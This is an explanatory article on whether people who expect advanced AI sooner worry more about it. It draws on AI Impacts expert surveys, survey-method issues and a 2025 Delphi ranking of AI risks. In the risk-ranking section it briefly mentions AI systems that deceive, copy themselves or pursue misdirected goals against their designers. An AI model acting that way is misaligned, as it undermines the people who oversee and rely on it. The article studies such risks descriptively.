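# How concern about AI safety varies with expected timelines, among researchers and the public

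## What the surveys measure and why expected dates might matter

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of them. How urgent this work is depends partly on when machines will match or exceed human abilities, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. Researchers have asked AI specialists for such dates since at least 2009, and in several later surveys they also asked how likely advanced AI is to turn out badly. Pollsters have asked the public similar questions. Comparing the answers can show whether people who expect advanced AI sooner are also more worried about it, rank it higher among the world's problems, and are more willing to work on making it safe.

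Andrew Ng assumed such a link in 2015, when he argued that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about. Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and was then working at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He granted that overcrowding there might one day kill people, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he thought job losses were the bigger worry.

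Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019). Russell argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also thought the Mars comparison was a poor one, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments already spend heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

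Russell's reply shows that distance alone is no reason to wait. It does less against Ng's other point, that he did not know how to work productively on something so remote. Engineers can measure an asteroid's orbit; in 2015 nobody could say what design an advanced AI would have. Ng's centuries were also far from the typical specialist's answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median forecast of even odds on high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050, and nine in ten by 2075. (The "too far away" objection is among the sources of disagreement that surveys of AI experts have since tried to measure.)

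### What each question asks

An expected timeline is the date or range of dates by which a person thinks a given level of AI will exist. A preferred timeline is when that person thinks such AI should be built. Someone can expect it in five years but prefer that it be built in fifty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a survey question about preferred timelines, which asks when "we should build AGI" and offers four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not at full speed, and as fast as possible.

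An expected date is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it refers to. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, but studies define it differently. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the largest series of repeated surveys and asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had earlier set a lower bar, using the same term for a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) quotes that older definition and also one of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects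 rather than its abilities, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Other questions are about much narrower abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. An expert could answer 2030 to this question and 2060 to one about HLMI without contradiction.

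Surveys measure worry about AI in several ways. Concern is how worried a person says they are, or how likely and how bad they judge a harm to be. Grace and colleagues note that they cannot separate likelihood from severity, because a respondent who marks a scenario as deserving "extreme concern" may think it especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. An extinction-risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a probability. In the AI Impacts surveys it covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes other than everyone's death. Priority is where a person places AI risk when it competes with other problems for attention or money. Willingness is whether a person says they would work on AI safety, not whether they later do.

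People, Russell among them, score high on some of these measures and low on others. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked specialists when superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive. About two-thirds, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni concluded that few of the specialists saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had asked nobody about threats, and that by his logic one should also ignore climate change. In *Scientific American*, Russell wrote that there are probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines, but that researchers should still take the problem seriously.

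People can also consider a problem important without giving it priority. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents called one central safety problem (that advanced AI will do exactly what its users ask for and not what they want) very important or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. People may also be unwilling to work on a problem themselves but not mind if others do. Ng told Fortune (2016) that he had no objection to other people starting committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one.

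### Five ways dates and concern could be related

Several different processes could lead people who expect advanced AI sooner to report more worry in surveys, and at least one could hide that relationship.

People may worry about advanced AI only if they believe it will come at all. Among those who do, the expected date might make no difference to their level of concern. The way answers are coded can hide this pattern. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, which was sensible for their purpose but puts people who think HLMI will never arrive on the same scale as people who expect it late.

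Expecting a danger sooner may itself make people worry more. Most people give more weight to a danger within their own lifetime than to one in 2150, and an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. This is Ng's reasoning in reverse. If people do think this way, persuading someone that the date is earlier should make them more worried.

A common cause may explain both answers. Someone who has used recent systems a great deal, or who believes that AI is very powerful, may expect advanced AI sooner and also think it harder to control, without basing either opinion on the other. Familiarity is hard to pin down as a cause, because people can know AI well without knowing the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core safety concepts.

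Concern may also lead people to give earlier dates. A worried person may read each new result as a sign that advanced AI is near, or may name an early year to make a warning sound more urgent.

Some people also expect AGI soon because they are building it or looking forward to it, and they may think the risks are small. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, 16% chose "much faster". A sample that mixes such enthusiasts with alarmed people who give equally early dates could show no overall relation between dates and concern, even if the early dates greatly worry the second group.

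### The arithmetic of a deadline

When a question about risk has a deadline, part of the relation comes from multiplication. The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given year is the chance that the AI arrives by then, times the chance of catastrophe given that it has arrived:

risk by year *Y* = P(arrival by *Y*) × P(catastrophe given arrival)

This assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after arrival; a long delay would lower the figure. The three imaginary respondents below are all certain that the AI will arrive eventually.

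| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2050 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe given arrival | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Risk by 2050 | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Risk with no deadline | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A and B agree completely about how dangerous the technology is, but A expects it sooner, so A's estimate of the risk by 2050 is four times B's. If the question had no deadline, their estimates would be the same. A survey of people like them that asked about 2050 would link early dates with high risk estimates even if expected dates had no influence on how dangerous people thought AI was. C expects AI as late as B does but thinks it far more dangerous, and gives the same 2050 estimate as A.

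AI Impacts has used both forms. Its *FAQ* (2025) on methods explains that respondents are randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question, one of which adds "within the next 100 years". In 2023, 41% of those who saw that deadline gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who saw the same question without it. The median was 5% in both groups. The researchers' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so a deadline of 2050 would probably have made more difference than one a century away.

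### Less time for alignment work

The table uses the same level of danger on arrival for every date. Many people who worry about short timelines would dispute that because of the time needed for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. If alignment takes years of research, an early arrival leaves less time for it.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). He also guesses that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On those assumptions, the risk would be 40% if superintelligence arrived in 2032 and 20% if it arrived in 2052. Anyone who accepts this model has reason to give a higher risk estimate if they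 expect superintelligence sooner, even when a survey question sets no deadline.

He calls the estimates very uncertain, and the straight line is also a guess. Risk would fall quickly and then level off if the easy discoveries come first, but it would fall faster later on if the number of researchers keeps growing. Work done close to the date may also be worth more, because researchers can then be more confident that they are studying the techniques the first superintelligent system will use. This partly favours people with short timelines, whose experiments on today's systems are more likely to stay relevant.

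Later is not always better. McAleese separates state risks, which build up with every year of exposure (asteroids, nuclear war), from step risks, which are concentrated around a single event such as the creation of superintelligent AI. An aligned superintelligence could remove most other dangers, so delaying it prolongs exposure to them. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, he puts state risks at only about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of alignment work. But engineered pandemics and other human-made step risks come to roughly 8% this century, not far from Ord's 10% for AI. If those risks are growing, earlier AI might reduce the total. Delay could also make computer hardware so cheap that many small groups could build a superintelligence, with less money for safety and less chance of coordination. A person can therefore expect AI soon, think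 it dangerous, and still not want it postponed, which is one reason to distinguish expected timelines from preferred ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two answers move together across a group of people. If researchers record expected dates as years until advanced AI arrives, the correlation with concern is negative when people who expect it sooner tend to worry more. The correlation doesn't show whether expecting AI sooner makes people worry or worrying makes them expect it sooner.

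Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the date a respondent expects and the risk they estimate. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier and also gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. If analysts pool them with everyone else, early dates will tend to go with high risk estimates, even if the two are unrelated among people educated in the same region. Analysts can compare respondents who share such a factor, but only if they recorded it.

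A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance of HLMI by fixed years and others for the year by which it would reach fixed probabilities. The even-odds date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. The researchers also asked when all occupations would be automated, which should be close to when all tasks would be, and got 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks. Dates this sensitive to wording contain a lot of noise, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

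Non-response bias arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. However, the organisation kept the topic vague in its invitations and offered $50, and it found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so a greater willingness to respond among worried researchers is unlikely to explain that figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts one to the audience at a public event at Harvard, and found a median estimate in the 40–60% band before the event began. Some of the difference from 5% probably reflects the kind of person who attends such an event, along with slightly different wording, preset answer bands and a gap of more than two years.

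Random assignment deals with confounding because chance determines who receives what. AI Impacts assigns its question versions at random, so a difference between the groups must come from the wording or from chance, and chance explains little when the groups are large. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a belief about 2040, but they can run a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different information about timing and then report how worried they are. Even then, a text that makes AGI seem closer may also make AI seem more powerful, in which case researchers cannot attribute a difference in worry to the date alone.

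## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has put almost the same questions to AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The series is a repeated cross-section, with a fresh sample in each wave, so it tracks the profession rather than individual researchers. Between the first and last waves, the researchers' pooled forecast for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042. If researchers worry more when they expect advanced AI sooner, their risk estimates should have risen over the same period.

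### Who takes part

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her team write to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In the first two waves, these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal and found about 20,000 addresses. It received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses.

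Adding venues could have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind. However, Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. To test whether payment raised the response rate, the team offered one pilot group $50 and another nothing. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team then paid everyone.

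Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results of the fourth wave. It is an article from a Hungarian business news site, so its figures call for a little more caution than the peer-reviewed ones for 2022 and 2023. The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The team published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers, so even this newest wave reflects opinion before 2025. It probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

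### From three guesses to one date

The HLMI question is about when such machines will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them. Respondents are to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Half of them estimate how many years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

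The researchers then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs. The curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. It can rise very slowly, so it can fit the answers of people who think HLMI may be centuries away. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes close to the three points instead of exactly through them. The researchers then average everyone's probabilities for each future year, and the 50% date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

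The pooled date, when the average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, can differ from the typical respondent's date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. A minority who become very confident that HLMI will arrive early can therefore make the pooled date several years earlier while most of their colleagues' estimates hardly change.

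Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pointed out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. Small choices change the result only slightly. For example, the team first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

### The four waves compared

The surveys measure extreme risk in two ways. In one question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022, respondents have also received one of several versions of a direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The table uses the general version, which does not specify a deadline or a cause. In a separate question, respondents rate how much society should prioritise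 AI safety research compared with now.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2047 | 2042 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment: median | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: mean | not asked | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |
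| Want more safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The means are well above the medians on both questions because a minority of respondents give very high probabilities.

### Did concern rise as dates came forward?

Researchers became more favourable to safety work between 2016 and 2022, but their expected date for HLMI moved by only a year, so a large change in timelines does not explain the shift. The share who wanted more safety research rose from 49% to 68%. Respondents also gave higher ratings to the importance, urgency and difficulty of the problem that advanced AI may do what its users ask for rather than what they want. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

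The date then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. If nearer dates make researchers more worried, the effect should be easiest to see here. Yet the medians on both risk questions stayed at 5%, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Support for more safety research rose by only two percentage points.

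One possible explanation is that researchers had changed their sense of how close advanced AI was by less than the HLMI date suggests. The survey also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 milestones that appeared in both waves, the 50% dates became earlier by an average of one year, and 11 became later. Views about what would follow HLMI were also stable. In both years, the median respondent saw an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

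Between 2023 and December 2024 the date came forward by another five years, and the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%. A small shift in opinion can produce this doubling, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and few answers fall between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version gave at least 10%, so a few more people giving 10% were enough to move the median. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports for 2023 to 18.3%.

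The results are similar when all versions of the extinction question are combined. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in the latest wave gave at least a 10% chance. The 2023 figure is about 47% when its three versions are weighted by the number of people who answered each. Samples of this size usually differ by no more than about three points by chance, so the rise among those who took part was probably real. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, which makes it harder to say whether views changed across the whole profession.

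Other answers changed little. The shares of respondents who thought AI-made misinformation and mass manipulation deserved substantial or extreme concern fell by two or three points. 34% said a slower pace of progress than today's would make them most optimistic, compared with 35% a year earlier. But the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, while the share who wanted faster progress fell from 39% to 34%.

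Over the eight years, researchers' forecast dates moved earlier and their concern rose somewhat, but mostly at different times. The safety-research question measures concern imperfectly because researchers answer it relative to the current level. If society gave safety research more attention in 2024 than in 2016, a researcher who answered "more" both times wanted a higher level in 2024.

In 2019 a different team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a 2% chance, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts waves before and after. Worry might have fallen and then risen again, or the difference might come from recruitment, definitions or the order of questions. The three-point difference is larger than any change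 in the AI Impacts median for that question between 2016 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20%, as in 2016, so if the two series are comparable, the decline in optimism came after 2019.

### Group trends and individual beliefs

Even if concern had risen as expected timelines shortened, the trend would not show that the researchers with the shortest timelines were the most worried. The hypothetical profession below has two halves of equal size.

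| | First wave: years to HLMI | First wave: risk | Second wave: years to HLMI | Second wave: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half who expect it earlier | 20 | 5% | 15 | 5% |
| Half who expect it later | 40 | 5% | 35 | 15% |
| Average | 30 | 5% | 25 | 10% |

By the second wave, the more worried researchers are the ones who expect HLMI later. The averages alone seem to show people becoming more worried as HLMI comes closer, because the expected wait falls by five years while the risk estimate doubles.

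Researchers who expected advanced AI sooner may have been more worried than their colleagues in both 2022 and 2023, while something else lowered everyone's risk estimates. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two open letters warned of dangers from AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have changed risk estimates without changing expected dates, or changed both for different reasons.

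Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing people within one wave. The team has published the anonymised answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analysing them. However, no published analysis appears to link each respondent's HLMI date to the same person's risk estimate. Adamczewski's reanalysis is about the dates. Another reanalysis, of the 2022 answers, divided respondents by experience and by how much they had thought about the subject. Grace and colleagues also compared groups and found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, while seniority made little difference.

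The data would support such an analysis. In 2023 about 1,700 people gave usable answers to the HLMI question, and nearly all respondents answered the one about long-run outcomes. With that many answers, even a correlation of 0.05 would be distinguishable from chance. Respondents also answered the long-run question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so an early date does not raise their risk estimate just by making HLMI more likely to arrive in time, as it can when a question has a deadline. An analyst would do better to rank the dates than to use their raw values, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. It would also help to look separately at people educated in different regions and at those who saw different versions of the date question.

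### Tasks and occupations

An analyst would also have to choose which expected date to use, because the date for all occupations, which the team calls full automation of labour, is much later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022 (2060 and 2164), 69 years in 2023 (2047 and 2116) and 56 years in December 2024 (2042 and 2098).

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team randomly assigned the two questions to different participants. If both questions describe the same event, the gap between the answers is a very large framing effect.

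In their earlier preprint, Grace and colleagues listed several differences between the questions that might explain the gap between the two answers, but they did not know which ones did. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This seems unlikely to account for a 69-year gap unless respondents thought such a disruption very probable. People who received the occupations question had also just estimated dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real surgeon or electrician may make automation seem harder than the phrase "every task" does. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although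 the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The pooled forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation are much closer at the early end. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. Most of the difference is in how much probability respondents assigned to very late dates, which seems to change a great deal when the question is reworded.

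The survey also provides a third, indirect estimate, based on how much of the distance to human-level ability respondents said their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting the same rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is a crude check because it assumes steady progress and covers one area at a time.

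Given the gap between answers to the two questions, many researchers may have no settled expected date for their concern to depend on. Someone who would have answered 2047 to one question and 2116 to the other does not have a single belief about timing.

### How noise weakens a correlation

If the dates people give are partly guesses made on the spot, an analysis of individual answers will understate any link with concern. Statisticians describe the amount of noise with a number called reliability. It is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real, stable differences between people. A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0.5 means that half the variation is random. Random errors do not change how far two answers tend to rise and fall together, but they spread each set of answers more widely. A correlation is measured against that spread, so it gets smaller:

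observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of dates × reliability of concern)

Suppose the true correlation between dates and concern is 0.5 (ignoring its sign), and the reliabilities are 0.5 for dates and 0.7 for concern. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √0.35, or about 0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two answers have in common, so that share would appear to be about 9% when it is really 25%. These reliabilities are illustrative. To measure the real ones, the team would have to ask the same people the same questions twice.

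If the true correlation were 0.2, the same noise would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.12. A sample of 149 people, the number who answered the general extinction question in 2022, would fail to detect a correlation that small more often than not. A small survey that finds no relation between expected timelines and concern is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated, which may be wrong here. Half of the respondents give the chance of HLMI by fixed years, and all of them give the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who tends to give high percentages for anything uncertain would seem both to expect HLMI early and to be worried, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

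### Disputes over the method

Critics have asked whether worried researchers are more likely to take the survey. The vague invitation, the payment and the answers of people who had thought little about the subject are all evidence against this explanation for the 5% median. AI Impacts has also replied that about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and that the median would still have been 5% even if those who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been the least concerned. It also notes that only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

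An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results would predict about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, had a response rate of 4%. In the 2023 survey, women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who studied for their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They tend to give earlier dates and higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would make the published dates slightly too late and the published risk slightly too low.

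These replies are convincing for the 2023 median but weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. They also do not show whether the correlation between predicted dates and concern among respondents matches the one in the profession as a whole. If researchers tended to respond because they were either excited about fast progress or worried about risk, respondents who didn't expect fast progress would mostly be there because they were worried. Respondents who gave later dates would then tend to be more concerned, even if dates and concern were unrelated in the profession.

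Another complaint is that the extinction questions are too vague. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". He also objected that the scenarios did not make clear what the AI could do or when. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She has since accepted part of the criticism, writing in the AI Impacts FAQ that it is unclear how much of their probability respondents put on literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low.

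Van Erven's point about timing matters particularly for any link between expected timelines and concern. If one respondent imagines a catastrophe in 2035 and another imagines one in 2150, they are estimating the risk of different events, and part of the link would come from this difference.

Some critics doubt that respondents who answer 5% believe the probability is 5%. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in two ways. The estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a minute probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, that it knows of only one study that found the effect, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher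 figures. The first and third replies are reasonable, but the second only shows that others should repeat the experiment. If the effect applied to AI researchers, the ranking of their answers might still be informative, but the numbers themselves would mean very little.

Critics have also objected to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on AI risk. Grace says funding for this kind of research has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Other researchers can check the analysis because the answers are public and the team registered its plan for the 2023 wave in advance.

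The broadest objection is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are not expert forecasters. They point out that most of the answers must be far from the truth because they vary so widely, and that small changes in the wording of questions affect the answers. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, and that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

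This objection weakens the use of 2042 as a prediction much more than it weakens a study of whether expected dates and concern are linked. A researcher who wrongly expects HLMI in 2035 may worry about it as much as one who turns out to be right.

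## How AI researchers rank AI risks and other problems

The AI Impacts surveys show how much risk researchers see in advanced AI, but not how they rank that risk against their other worries. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about deepfakes or climate change.

Researchers can compare the danger of losing control of advanced AI with nearer harms from AI, such as fraud or disinformation, or compare AI with the world's other problems, such as pandemics and poverty. Expected timelines could affect both comparisons, because a danger that seems decades away is easier to rank below one that is already here. Four large studies of experts give evidence on the first comparison. None of them asked people to choose between AI and other world problems, although a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers used nuclear war as a point of comparison.

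### A panel of risk specialists

The most detailed and most recent ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts in 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees its members' anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could give reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons, and could change their own answers. They did the same again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

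The repetition helps remove disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently. Anonymity makes it harder for well-known members to sway the rest. But the process also means that the final answers are no longer 272 independent opinions.

Nearly all the panellists (269) had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company. The panel is therefore made up of risk specialists and is not a representative sample of AI researchers. Some panellists put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts.

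For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The severity figures below are for a scenario in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. In a separate question, all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. A dash marks a risk outside the top five on that question.

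| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chose it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | – |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | – |
| Disinformation and influence | – | – | 22.1% |
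| Loss of consensus reality | – | – | 21.6% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems that can do things such as deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whether through misuse, accident or a system's own misdirected goals. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead to the release of unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread by accident, and "disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns.

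The exact order of the risks means little because the results are close. The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points on severity. When the experts each chose three of the 24 risks, only about 14 more of the 272 picked the most popular risk than picked dangerous capabilities. An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5%, and the most popular risk got only about twice that.

### Average harm and the chance of catastrophe

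False information ranked among the top five risks by severity, but AI misalignment (systems that act against their designers' or users' goals) did not. Yet the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, compared with 12.8% for false information. This can happen because severity is averaged over five levels, so a risk that is very likely to do moderately serious damage can rank above one that is more likely to be catastrophic.

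Suppose an expert gives these points to two imaginary risks:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Risk B | 0 | 10 | 35 | 50 | 5 | 3.5 |

Risk B has the higher average, although Risk A is four times as likely to be catastrophic. The average also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the top step can be far larger than the ones below it. For deaths, the study defines "substantial" as 1 to 99, "severe" as up to a million, and "catastrophic" as anything above that. The chance of catastrophe is a better measure for someone mainly worried about extinction, though it still counts both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity as catastrophic.

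### Why the experts' two lists differ

Weapons and power centralisation are near the top of both lists, but overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns and only twentieth on severity. One reason may be that the two rankings come from different sets of experts. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one, but all of them could choose any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their own field that were prominent in their minds, or cared about harms the severity scale did not capture well.

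A third possibility, based on the written reasons, is that experts used their three choices in different ways. One left out probable harms that they expected governments and engineers to deal with, and chose harms that would be hard to reverse, including overreliance. Another chose biased systems, AI-driven scams and misinformation because these risks "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs." The public data would allow a partial check. If specialists on overreliance chose it less often than everyone else did, the difference in who answered would explain part of the gap.

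### How a five-year window brings in expected dates

The severity question had a 2030 deadline, so panellists' timelines could affect how they ranked the risks as well as how large they estimated each one to be. Suppose two panellists agree that AI with dangerous capabilities would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, which makes the risk 20%. The other gives it a 10% chance, which makes the risk 4%. If both put the risk from disinformation at 12%, they will rank the two risks in opposite orders.

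Some panellists reasoned in this way about misalignment. One expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought catastrophe quite likely if developers carried on as now. Another doubted that a single superintelligent system would appear within five years, expected many narrow systems pursuing their own small goals instead, and so put less weight on the extremes. A third did not think any existing tool could form its own goals.

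Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year window so that the experts could draw on trends they could already see. This is a serious limitation for ranking AI risks in general, because it excludes any catastrophe an expert expects in 2035. The researchers asked about severity, vulnerability, responsibility and concern, but not about expected dates, so nobody can use the answers to test how much of the disagreement comes from timing.

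### Eleven scenarios over thirty years

A longer window did not bring advanced AI to the top. In 2023 Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 AI researchers eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
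| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

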